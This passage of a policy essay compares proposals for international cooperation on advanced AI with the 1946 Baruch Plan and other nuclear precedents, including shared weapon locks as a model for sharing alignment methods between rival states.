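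The partnership might make that rivalry worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage any rival project that came close to dominating them. Belfield argued in 2024 that a joint project would frighten rivals less than a purely American one, because Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack without its allies finding out. The partners could also show China some of their risk assessments without revealing how the models work. This is plausible, but Beijing might see little difference between an American project and one in which America makes the final decisions.

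### The Baruch Plan and after

In June 1946 the United States, represented by Bernard Baruch, proposed that a United Nations authority own or control the world's uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union, which had spied on the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in 1949.

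Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI resemble Baruch's and face some of the same obstacles. The leader would have to stop while it was ahead, and the others would have to accept inspectors before they had caught up. Inspection might be easier in one respect, because Belfield points out that only one to three companies worldwide carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods. But a model's weights are far easier to copy and hide than a bomb.

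States have shared strategic technology when they needed something from their partners, as the United States needed foreign ground stations, or when the work had no direct military use, as at CERN. Rivals have also cooperated against a danger both feared. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons but negotiated a treaty to stop other countries from getting them. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States also shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

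Those locks are the most useful precedent for AI, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a powerful system. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that solved part of the alignment problem would have good reason to give the solution away, even during a race. Sharing it would require no treaty or inspectors, and the rival would only have to check that the method worked, not trust the state that shared it. A government would probably still withhold any safety method that also made its models more capable.
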